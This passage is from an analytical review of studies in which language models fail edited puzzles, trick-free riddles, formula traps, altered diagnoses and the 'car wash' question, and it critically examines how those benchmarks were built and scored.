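Every model did worse on the easier questions. The four that used a reasoning mode (o3, o1, R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) scored highest on the unpuzzles.

The low scores are partly a result of how the researchers made the set. They told the writers to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try another edit if they didn't. The scores therefore don't measure how often models fail on edited puzzles in general. The filter may also have lowered scores most for the models that the writers used for checking. In one example in the instructions, Gemini gave the old answer, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell the most, although it was also one of the oldest models in the test.

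*Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents RoR-Bench, a Chinese test set that pairs original problems with edited versions. It has 158 pairs of text problems and 57 pairs that use images. Seventeen people collected simple problems, mostly brain teasers and children's puzzles, and changed the wording as little as possible. Each edited problem had to have only one reasonable answer and need a different method from the original, so changing the numbers was not enough. The researchers chose originals that leading models could already solve, but they didn't require models to fail on the edited versions.

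In one problem, a boat that sails at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current, and the solver must find how long the return trip takes. The boat covers 8 × 18 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. In the edited version, the boat *drifts* downstream, so it covers only 8 × 3 = 24 km and returns in 2 hours. o1 still calculated 144 km and answered 12 hours.

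Yan and colleagues ran each text problem five times on every model and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. They had to instruct GPT-4o to accept the official answers, because otherwise it would criticize the edited problem instead of a model's wrong answer.

The average score fell by 52 points. o1 fell from 86.1% on the original problems to 29.9% on the edited ones, and DeepSeek R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. o1 was wrong on all five attempts for more than half of the edited problems, so these errors were not random. No model scored above 15% on the 32 edited problems that have no solution.

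Reasoning mode did not help Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 25.1% on the edited problems with it and 26.8% without it. This is a better comparison than the ranking on Unpuzzles, where the models with a reasoning mode also differed from the others in age and training.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, wrote 149 variations on 25 classic puzzles and tested eleven models. These are the scores on the variations:

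| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| o3 | 59.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 49.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.3% |
| Phi 4 | 32.2% |
| Llama 3.1 | 30.9% |
| GPT-4o | 29.5% |
| InternLM | 26.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.1% |

The paper describes the models as nearly perfect on the original puzzles and worse than people on the variations, but it gives no scores for either claim, so readers can't calculate how much each model's performance dropped.

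Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also compare "thinking" with "non-thinking" models. But these pairs are different models, such as o3 and GPT-4o, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a reasoning mode. The newer model in a pair also sometimes failed where the older one succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 37 variations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed, but failed on 25 that the older model had solved.

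The newest models in these studies date from the first half of 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Testing newer models would not fully resolve this uncertainty, because Unpuzzles and RoR-Bench are public and those models may have trained on the edited puzzles too.

### What the wrong answers contain

A fall in the score doesn't show that a model used the old solution, so the Unpuzzles researchers also checked the answers for "context corruption", meaning wrong or unnecessary material from the original puzzle or its solution. In the worst cases, which they call "delirium", the model repeated the old solution almost exactly. The table shows how many of the 97 answers contained context corruption, and what happened in those cases.

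| Model | Contained old material | Correct anyway | Repeated old solution, wrong | Wrong in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80 | 7 | 40 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 76 | 13 | 31 | 32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41 | 4 | 14 | 23 |
| o1 | 38 | 6 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 4 | 20 | 10 |

The researchers left out o3 and R1, which often gave only a final answer. They report that these two models' wrong answers were usually the answers to the original puzzles.

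o1 got 39 unpuzzles wrong, and 32 of those answers contained old material. For GPT-4o, it was 63 out of 78. Recall of the original therefore probably played a part in about four-fifths of both models' errors. The rest need some other explanation.

On the changed chameleon puzzle, o1 reached the correct answer but relied on the familiar remainder argument, which is not enough to prove it. o1 worked through the remainders, found that maroon was the only colour they allowed, and concluded that all the chameleons could turn maroon. The remainders only rule out the other colours, and don't show that maroon can be reached. Pairing off the equal groups would show this, but o1 never mentioned it. Gemini 1.5 Pro also started with remainders, and got the answer wrong.

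A model can also make up a fact to support an answer it recalls. In a familiar riddle, a condemned man must choose between a room of fires, a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years. The lions are the safe choice because they must be dead. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues changed the three years to three days and put the fire in a fireplace. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models in their example all still chose the lions, saying that lions would be dead or nearly dead after three days without food.

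A model that disagrees with the official answer isn't always wrong. In another of these riddles, a man's dog crosses a river in heavy rain without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The familiar answer is that the river was frozen. In the edited version, the day is hot and the official answer is that the dog is bald. That fits the text, but a model could reasonably reject it without having recalled the familiar answer, since nothing in the riddle explains how a bald dog got across.

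RoR-Bench has a similar problem. In one of its original puzzles, four people with crossing times of 1, 2, 5 and 10 minutes must cross a river within 17 minutes. They have one swimming ring, which two people can share, and someone has to bring it back for the others. The edited version says that only non-swimmers need the ring and that the first three people can swim, so everyone can cross in 10 minutes. When Yan and colleagues gave o1 an English translation, its plan still had someone carry the ring back, and they describe the model as tricked. But the question asks only for a crossing within 17 minutes, and the old plan still achieves that under the new rules.

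Translation can also introduce an ambiguity. In one pair of problems, the original has two cars start from different cities and drive towards each other. In the edited version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. The English translation uses the phrase "in the opposite directions", which could also describe two cars approaching each other, an ambiguity noted in GPT-4.5's output. The Chinese phrase means something closer to "back to back".

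### The same logic in a different story

The Unpuzzles researchers also tested whether models could solve the easy problems when they no longer resembled famous ones. They took 64 unpuzzles with simple answers, such as a number, and had o1 and a Gemini Flash model rewrite them in new contexts. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans. Whenever fans of two different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The Spurs and Arsenal fans can pair off, so everyone can end up supporting Chelsea.

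| Model | Puzzles | Unpuzzles | Context-shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |

All nine models did better on the context-shifted items than on the unpuzzles. The gain ranged from 5 points (only three questions) for o3 to 19 points for GPT-4o. The researchers conclude that resemblance to the famous puzzle hurt performance, and that the models had some ability to solve the easy problems.

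The way items were selected probably exaggerates the gain. The writers kept unpuzzles that models failed, but kept a context-shifted item only if the model that wrote it could solve it. This would tend to make the context-shifted items look easier even if both versions were equally hard. Selection doesn't easily explain why so many wrong answers contained the old solution, so those answers are better evidence of recall than the gain is. It would be cleaner to write both versions first and keep them regardless of how any model did.

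On these 64 items, o3 scored no lower on the unpuzzles than on the puzzles, although its score fell by 13.4 points on the full set. The two tables are inconsistent, however. A score of 87.6% on all 97 puzzles means that o3 solved 85 of them, but 73% of the 64 is only 47. That would require 38 correct answers on the other 33 puzzles. The researchers must have run or marked the two tests differently, so only comparisons within the same table are reliable.

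### Did the model assume a misquotation?

A person who hears a famous puzzle with one detail wrong may assume that the speaker misremembered it, and answer the version they think was meant. A language model could be doing the same. Users often make typing mistakes, and they usually want a model to answer the question they meant.

One variation in PHANTOM RECALL can be read as the original puzzle. In the original, three ants at the corners of a triangle each pick a direction at random and walk along the edges. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible cases, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variation, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the official answer is 0. GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4. One explained that it took the phrase to mean "randomly pick a direction". That seems reasonable,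 because picking at random makes little sense when there is only one option.

The objection is weaker for other edits. A user could easily type 15 instead of 13, but is unlikely to write "five dead people" by accident.

Models score better on the context-shifted items, which suggests that resemblance to the famous puzzle matters but doesn't show why. Removing the resemblance should help a model that was reciting the old solution. It should also help a model that was correcting what looked like a misquotation, because there is no longer a famous version to correct it to.

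Telling the model that the wording is correct is a more direct test. Yan and colleagues added a prompt which guaranteed that the problems contained no mistakes and told the model to follow their literal meaning. These are some of the results:

| Model | Originals | Originals with warning | Edited | Edited with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 86.1% | 86.2% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 80.9% | 79.0% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
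| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 26.8% | 35.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 81.9% | 44.4% | 20.9% | 31.9% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.0% | 87.1% | 24.9% | 31.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.5% | 86.1% | 22.7% | 26.3% |

The warning reduced the average gap between the original and edited problems only from 52 points to 47 across all models, with both gaps measured from the scores on the original problems without a warning. It should have helped much more if the models had mostly been correcting what they took to be typos. It did help o1 by 11 points, so some of the errors may have come from treating the edited problem as a misquotation.

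The boat problem also suggests that o1 may have been treating the change as a mistake. It missed the change when the boat was "drifting" and when it was "floating", but noticed it when the problem used both words. Two words are less likely than one to look like a mistake, but they are also harder to overlook, so this doesn't prove the explanation.

In another test, Yan and colleagues showed the model the original problem and its solution before giving it the edited one, so that it could compare the two and see that something had changed. When they also included the warning, o1's score rose to 49.4%, the highest of the nine models in the main results for this test.

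Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tried a longer prompt with instructions not to use memorized solutions or assume a standard interpretation. Scores for the five open models rose by 4.7 to 10.1 points. The prompt also included instructions to read the problem twice, work step by step and check the answer, so the warning alone may not explain the whole gain.

Warnings can also lower a model's score. Gemini 2.0 Pro scored 81.9% on the original RoR-Bench problems, but 44.4% when told to read them literally. In one of these problems, a stranger proposes a coin game and the question is whether the game is fair. Gemini refused to answer because the problem didn't define "fair".

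## Problems where the usual method does not apply

A model can fail an altered question without remembering the answer to the original. It may recognize the type of problem and use the method that usually works, even though a stated condition rules that method out. Many of the edited puzzles described so far don't show whether a model recalled the answer or misapplied the method, because they keep the original's numbers and the old method leads to the old answer.

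A tester can distinguish recall of a memorized answer from habitual use of a method by changing the numbers along with the condition. In RoR-Bench's boat problem, the memorized answer is 12 hours. Suppose a boat that sails at 20 km/h in still water drifts for 6 hours on a 4 km/h current and then sails back. It drifts 24 km and returns at 16 km/h, so the return takes 1.5 hours. A model that overlooks the drifting and uses the usual method gets an outward distance of 6 × 24 = 144 km and a return trip of 9 hours. An answer of 12 hours would suggest recall, while 9 hours would suggest habitual use of the method.

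### Riddles without a trick

The misapplied heuristic can be as general as "look for a trick". In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In their opening example, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday, which is possible because his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, three days after he arrived. The version they tested has him arrive on Sunday and stay one night. Another riddle asks what you call a fly without wings, and the answer is "a walk". The altered version asks about a fly *with* wings, so the answer is "a fly".

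Nine models were asked all 60 questions ten times each, for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. In addition, 100 people answered six questions each, three of each kind. The models averaged 84.9% on the riddles and 50.7% on the trick-free versions, while people averaged 50.5% on the riddles and 80.5% on the trick-free versions.

The table also shows how many of the 30 riddles each model could recite almost word for word.

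| Model | Riddles | Trick-free twins | Riddles recited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |

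In 90.8% of the models' errors on the twins, the model had looked for a trick. People typically made the opposite mistake of reading the question literally, which accounted for 57.6% of their errors on the real riddles.

An answer that relies on a trick can be correct. Fascendini and colleagues had planned to accept one answer to each question, but found that some questions had more than one that worked. For their main results, they therefore accepted a list of alternatives, including a horse named Sunday that leaves on a Monday. The list is probably still too short. In one riddle, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each, because they are a grandfather, a father and a son. In the riddle's twin there are four fish, and the only accepted explanation is that there are four people, although three people could also have one each, with a fish left over.

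The 90.8% also combines two kinds of mistake that the marking did not separate. One riddle describes something that lives when you feed it and dies when you give it water, and the answer is fire. In the twin, it thrives when you give it water. Still answering "fire" may come from memory of the original riddle, while making up a new pun must come from a habit.

A memory check by Fascendini and colleagues helps a little. They gave each model the first 40% of the words of each real riddle, asked it to continue the text exactly, and scored how closely its continuation matched the original. When this recall score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of solving the riddle were 1.43 times as high, and the odds of solving its trick-free twin were 0.76 times as high. A model that would otherwise solve each question half the time would then solve the riddle about 59% of the time and the twin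 about 43%.

So some of the errors probably come from remembering the particular riddle. Memory can't explain all of them, because Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recited the same number of riddles, yet one solved about a third of the twins and the other most of them. The most widely copied riddles may also sound the most like riddles, in which case recall would predict errors without causing them.

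Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models ran in a reasoning mode, and the request for a one-sentence explanation left little room for a chain of thought. The test therefore measured quick answers, not how the models would do with time to work through the question. The researchers switched reasoning off for Qwen3.5, whose long responses kept timing out, and left the other models on their default settings. Anyone repeating the test should check those defaults, since some hidden reasoning could explain Gemini 3.1 Pro's unusually good score.

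### Overriding a stated condition

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studies models that do write a long chain of thought. It uses the term *reasoning rigidity* for cases where a model understands an unusual condition but overrides it in favour of a familiar solution. Its test set, ReasoningTrap, has 164 items: 34 altered problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition; 50 altered problems from MATH500, a widely used set of competition-style questions; and 80 puzzles built around ten familiar ideas.

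For the mathematics problems, a language model proposed five altered versions of each of 220 originals, or 1,100 in total. A second model filtered these, and a person checked the ones that passed, leaving 84.

Jang and colleagues describe three ways in which models override a condition:

- **Interpretation overload.** The model considers several readings of a plain statement and settles on an unnatural one. In Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle, each pair of rabbits produces a new pair every month once it is old enough, which makes 144 pairs in the twelfth month. The altered version says that the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model dismissed this as too trivial, took it to mean "temporarily infertile", and went back to the Fibonacci numbers.
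- **Input distrust.** The model decides that the user has made a mistake. The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, and three disks take seven moves. One prompt says outright that it is not a Tower of Hanoi problem. The model treated this as a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi.
- **Partial instruction attention.** The model follows only some of the instructions, usually the last or most noticeable ones. One case that seems to fit is an altered AIME problem in which z is a positive real number. Models treated z as a complex number with modulus 4, which would also allow −4 and 4i.

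The researchers then wrote three hints based on these patterns, adding that the problem contained no typos. The hints raised the scores of Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode, but most of the errors remained. Its score rose from 30% to between 36% and 43% on the altered AIME problems, and from 31% to between 32% and 41% on the altered MATH500 problems.

Four of the models can run with reasoning mode on or off, which gives a direct comparison:

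| Model | AIME, off | AIME, on | MATH500, off | MATH500, on | Puzzles, off | Puzzles, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51% | 47% | 36% | 32% | 73% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52% | 46% | 50% | 48% | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3-32B | 43% | 30% | 47% | 31% | 68% | 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43% | 21% | 54% | 23% | 65% | 38% |

Reasoning mode almost never helped, and it hurt both Qwen models badly. But the mathematics scores are hard to trust, because three of the six sample problems that Jang and colleagues print have faulty official answers.

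One problem asks for all real solutions of (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2, given that x isn't 1. The official answer is 3 and −1, but the denominator is zero at x = −1, so the only solution is 3.

In another problem, the letters a to i stand for the numbers 1 to 9 in some order, and a to f must be six consecutive numbers, also in any order. The task is to find the smallest positive value of (abc − def)/(ghi). The official answer is 1/36, which uses 2 to 7 for the first six letters. Using 1 to 6 gives a smaller value, (1×5×6 − 2×3×4)/(7×8×9) = 6/504 = 1/84.

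The third problem is to find the least possible value of a + b, where b can be any number greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1. The official answer adds 1, as if b could equal 1.

Six samples are too few to estimate how many of the 84 problems are wrong. But the errors could affect the comparison as well as the scores, because a model gets no credit for noticing the zero denominator, and a long chain of thought makes noticing it more likely.

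The printed puzzles look better. One asks which of twelve identical coins is heavier, and another asks how to measure 3 gallons when one of the jugs holds exactly 3. At least one isn't a strict trap item, because the usual method is unnecessary but would still work. In that puzzle, a new car arrives at a partly full garage with infinitely many spaces, and the official answer is to park it in an empty one. The usual method, moving every car along one space, comes from the famous version, in which a hotel with infinitely many rooms is full and every guest moves up one room to make space.

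On the puzzles, Qwen3-32B seems to have found the simple solution and then abandoned it. GPT-4o mini compared the first 15 paragraphs of each chain of thought with the official solution. It found a match in 96% of the runs with reasoning mode on, but only 37% of the final answers were right. The 96% may be too high, since a single similar step was enough to count as a match.

Jang and colleagues also tried to measure how much of a chain of thought follows the old solution. They used a text-similarity score to decide whether each paragraph was closer to the solution of the original problem or to that of the altered one. The "contamination ratio" is the share of paragraphs closer to the original solution, and is unrelated to contamination of the training text. Accuracy held steady up to a ratio of about 40% and then dropped sharply. The measure is rough, because a paragraph that mentions the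 old solution only to reject it can also count as contaminated.

Long reasoning may not be the problem in itself. Cutting Qwen3-32B off after 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 30% to 51%, but lowered its score on the originals from 73% to 29%. OpenAI's o4-mini did better on the altered MATH500 problems when it reasoned for longer, scoring 27% at the lowest effort setting and 39% at the highest.

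### Formulas outside their valid range

Scientific formulas usually apply only under certain conditions, which makes them good material for traps. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) took 67 textbook problems about the atmosphere and changed one detail in each so that the standard method no longer worked. Before running the test, they calculated the wrong value that the standard method would give. Each original problem serves as the matched control for its altered version.

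The models had to answer by writing a short program, which the researchers then ran. This removes most arithmetic errors and shows which formula the model used.

One of the simplest traps changes a single word in a problem. The air gets 5°C warmer for every 100 km you go east, and the question is how fast the temperature changes in a 20 m/s wind. The trap replaces the original "east wind", which blows from the east and brings warmer air, with an "eastward wind", which blows towards the east and brings cooler air. The temperature therefore falls by 0.001°C per second, but 8 of 27 runs gave a rise at that rate.

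Another trap uses a formula for how fast warm air rises in the lowest layer of the atmosphere. The speed is the cube root of gFz/T, where g is gravity, F is the flow of heat at the surface, z is the depth of the layer and T is its temperature. The altered problem gives the average flow through the layer instead of the surface flow, with the flow decreasing linearly to zero at the top. The surface value must then be twice the average, which gives 3.53 m/s. Six runs used the average in the formula and got 2.80 m/s. In one of them, GPT-5.5 labelled the number as a layer average in its own program, then used it as the surface value.

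These are the six types of trap, with the share that the models solved:

| Trap type | What the model has to notice | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Regime boundary | A standard approximation is outside its valid range | 42% |
| Geometry | A detail of shape or position matters | 63% |
| Sign and direction | A quantity points the other way | 78% |
| Formula selection | The situation needs a related but different formula | 82% |
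| Definition | The question asks about a similar but different quantity | 86% |
| Averaging | An average is not the value the formula needs | 87% |

The best example of the first type has two balls, each 4 cm wide, on a frictionless surface at 43° north. Their centres start 8 cm apart, and they slide towards each other at equal speeds. Each path curves to the right because the Earth rotates. The task is to find the speed at which the balls just miss each other.

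The usual method treats the paths as nearly straight lines with a slight sideways drift. That is reasonable in the original problem, where the balls are much smaller relative to the gap. In this version, the balls are so large that their paths must curve a lot to avoid a collision. The usual method gives a speed of 3.98 millionths of a metre per second, at which the balls would collide. At the correct speed of 2.98 millionths, each ball follows a circle with a radius of only 3 cm. Eighteen of the 27 runs, from seven of the nine model configurations, gave exactly the predicted wrong value.

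There are only 67 traps across six types, so the 42% may depend on a few problems like this one. The order of the types is therefore less certain than the result for any single trap.

To account for general weakness, Ran and colleagues also looked at only the traps whose original problem the same model had solved. Failure rates on these ranged from 36% for the weakest configuration, Qwen 3.5 9B without reasoning mode, to 3% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with it. Reasoning mode lowered the rate for all four models they tested with and without it, including DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose rate fell from 21% to 6%. This result, from newer models and more carefully checked answers, is the opposite of what Jang and colleagues found.

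The 3% is probably too low. GPT-5.5 proposed most of the traps, and the researchers kept a trap only if a leading model could solve it, the opposite of the selection in Unpuzzles. Building the traps this way favours the strongest models, but it doesn't explain the improvement within the Qwen and DeepSeek families, which weren't used to write the traps.

Memorized answers probably don't explain much of the models' difficulty with the traps. Ran and colleagues also changed only the numbers in 346 problems from the larger benchmark that includes the traps. No model's score changed significantly, so the models could evidently apply the standard methods to new numbers. On the traps, they had trouble recognizing when to use a different method.

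A model may also replace a method named in the question with a more familiar one. In one benchmark problem, the solver must use Turner's coefficients for how a gas spreads to work out how far downwind of a chimney people can smell it on a totally overcast night. Twenty-three responses used Briggs's coefficients instead, and 21 of those called them Turner's. DeepSeek V4 Pro made another mistake by classifying the air as stable because it was night. This is a good rule for clear nights, when the ground cools quickly, but thick cloud slows the cooling and keeps the air neutral. Ran and colleagues don't count this problem as evidence of a limit on the models' ability, because the several published versions of Turner's curves give somewhat different answers.

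### A diagnosis that depends on one fact

Diagnosis rarely follows a formula, but doctors and models both learn how each disease typically presents. *MedEinst* has 5,383 pairs of cases that differ by a small edit to the patient's history or symptoms, and the edit changes the most likely diagnosis.

In one pair of problems, a 22-year-old man has sudden stabbing chest pain, trouble breathing, a fast heartbeat and low oxygen, and a relative has had a collapsed lung. In the control version, the man has had a collapsed lung himself, which makes another one likely. In the trap version, he has had a blood clot in a deep vein. Such a clot can travel to the lungs, so the official diagnosis is a pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery. The model shown in the paper still diagnosed a collapsed lung.

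Four physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and approved 96.1%, but they didn't have to be certain of a diagnosis. In practice, a doctor would order a scan for this patient.

The "bias trap rate" is the share of traps on which a model repeats the control's diagnosis, counting only pairs where it got the control right. To test MedEinst's claim that stronger models are more easily trapped, it helps to work out from the published scores how often each model solved the trap and how often it named some third disease. The last three columns of this table cover only the pairs where the model solved the control:

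| Model | Controls solved | Trap solved | Old diagnosis repeated | Other wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 29% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 20% | 61% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 29% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 29% | 43% | 27% |
| Lingshu-7B | 15% | 21% | 37% | 42% |

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B all solved 29% of the traps. GPT-5 repeated the old diagnosis more often than the other two only because it named a third disease less often. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, solved fewer traps than GPT-5 but repeated the old diagnosis least often of the five models, because its errors were more varied.

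Gemini 2.5 Pro fits the claim, since it was strong on the controls and did worse than the other large models on the traps. Among the ten general-purpose models in the study, the trap rate tends to rise with accuracy on the controls, but GPT-5 and Gemini account for much of that pattern. Baichuan-M2, a medical model, had the highest trap rate, 66%, even though it solved fewer controls than either of them. On the environmental traps, however, the stronger models had far fewer failures.

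The way MedEinst chose its cases makes the trap rate harder to interpret. It kept only cases where the source data rated two diseases almost equally likely, with a difference of less than 0.5%. The controls are therefore hard, and even the best models solve only about half of them. A model that can't tell the two diseases apart and always names the same one would get some controls right by luck, and would then count as trapped on every one of those pairs. To rule this out, a tester would have to ask the model separately how a previous blood clot affects the likely cause of sudden chest pain.

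## Everyday questions with an unstated requirement

In the traps described so far, the question usually includes the fact that rules out the familiar method. Everyday questions often leave such facts out because people take them for granted. An *unstated requirement* is a condition that any workable answer must meet but that isn't in the question.

Suppose you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should you walk or drive? You should drive, because the car has to be there. The heuristic of walking to nearby places leads to the lure answer, "walk".

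### The car wash question

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post of 15 February 2026, in which four chat assistants all recommended walking. Four days later Opper, a company that sells access to other companies' models, published a larger test, described in Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Opper put the question to 53 models on their default settings, with no other instructions. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason.

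On a single run, 11 of the 53 models chose to drive. Opper then asked every model ten times, and only five were right every time.

| Correct out of ten | Number of models | Which |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite) |
| 8 | 2 | GLM-5, Grok-4-1 Reasoning |
| 7 | 1 | GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Including Gemini 2.5 Pro (4) and GPT-OSS-120B (1) |
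| 0 | 33 | Including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and every Llama and Mistral model |

These are Opper's own figures, and the article recommends an Opper product to help with such errors, though Opper has also put the data from every run online. Ten runs give only a rough score. Gemini 2.5 Pro is listed twice, once in an EU version, and scored 4 and 2.

A model can answer correctly without noticing the requirement. On the single run, two Perplexity models, Sonar and Sonar Pro, chose to drive because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them supposedly pollutes more than driving 50 metres. Over the ten runs, Sonar kept making this argument but chose to walk every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, got all ten right, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro got only four. Flash Lite may simply have leaned towards driving.

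IBM scientist Chris Hay says in *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 scored 8 with reasoning and 0 without it, but Kimi K2 Thinking scored 2 and Sonar Reasoning Pro scored 0.

There seem to be no published results for models released since September 2026. Opper has one answer each from two slightly older models. Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive and GPT-5.5 chose to walk. Five of six models chose to drive in a later Opper poll, *I want to wash my car*. One of the five was GPT-5.2, which had scored 0 out of 10 in February.

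One answer per model is weak evidence of improvement, especially now that the question is famous. Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says in the same article that models have already learned it. In a further poll by Opper, one model's answer cited the published finding that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 pass the test, so the answer probably came from a web search. A tester who wants to measure reasoning should use a different question and turn off web search.

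### Could "walk" be a reasonable answer?

The question doesn't say where the car is. If it is already at the car wash, you can walk. A listener might even prefer that reading, because someone who had to take the car there would hardly need to ask. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Wunderlich assumes the car is at home and so treats this advice as absurd, but it makes sense if the car is already there.

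Most of the wrong answers don't fit the reading that the car is already at the car wash. According to Wunderlich, the models justified these answers by saying that 50 metres is a short distance and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. A model that assumed the car was already there would have little reason to mention the fuel saved by leaving it at home.

Opper also had Rapidata, a company that collects answers from the public, give about 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% said "drive". Wunderlich's table shows seven of the 53 models scoring higher than that, so people beat 46 models, not 48 as he concludes. GPT-5 did about as well as people, with 7 out of 10.

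The other 28.5%, who chose "walk", may not have read the question carefully, so their answers don't prove that it is ambiguous. Wunderlich describes them as having "two buttons and no time to think". If careless people pressed a button at random, half of them would choose "drive", so 57% of the whole group would have had to answer at random to produce 28.5% "walk" answers, which seems like a lot. But if careless people glanced at the distance and chose "walk", only 28.5% of the group would have had to be careless, and they would have made the same mistake as the models.

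The survey didn't ask people for their reasons, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. More careful people do seem to notice such requirements. Li and colleagues paid trained raters to judge similar questions for their CORE-100 set, and the raters chose the workable option 96.5% of the time. However, the researchers also used these ratings to decide which questions to keep.

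Adding that the car is in the driveway would rule out the other reading. If the model still answered wrongly, that would show that ambiguity was not the cause. But the added detail might also act as a hint about the car, so a correct answer would be hard to interpret.

### How distance affects the answer

Li and colleagues measured how strongly a model prefers one answer to the other, which reveals more than the answer alone. They used seven models with openly available weights, because anyone who runs such a model can read off the probability it gives to any next word. After the question they added the start of an answer, "Final:", and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is

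s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means the model prefers walking, and a negative score means it prefers driving. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The models write nothing in this test, so the score measures their preference without a chain of thought.

With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models gave "walk" a higher probability than "drive" in all six wordings of the question. Qwen3.5-27B's score averaged +2.2, which makes "walk" about nine times as probable as "drive". The seventh model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, gave "drive" the higher probability in all six wordings and averaged −2.4.

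The researchers then tried 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash question and for one about going out for coffee. Distance should decide the answer for coffee, but the right answer for the car wash is to drive at any distance. If the requirement decided a model's answer, its car wash score would be negative at every distance and its graph would be flat. If the requirement were just one consideration among several, the car wash curve would fall with distance like the coffee curve, but sit lower.

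In all seven models, the car wash curve fell with distance and sat lower than the coffee curve:

| Model | Coffee score at 10 m | Car wash score at 10 m | Prefers driving to coffee from | Prefers driving to car wash from | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | −10.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m | −7.1 |
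| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | Never | 3 km | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | −2.5 |

So the errand did have some effect on the models' answers. Qwen3-4B favored driving to the car wash once the distance reached 1 km, but favored driving to the coffee shop only once it reached 10 km. But at short distances, it favored walking so strongly that the unstated requirement couldn't reverse its answer.

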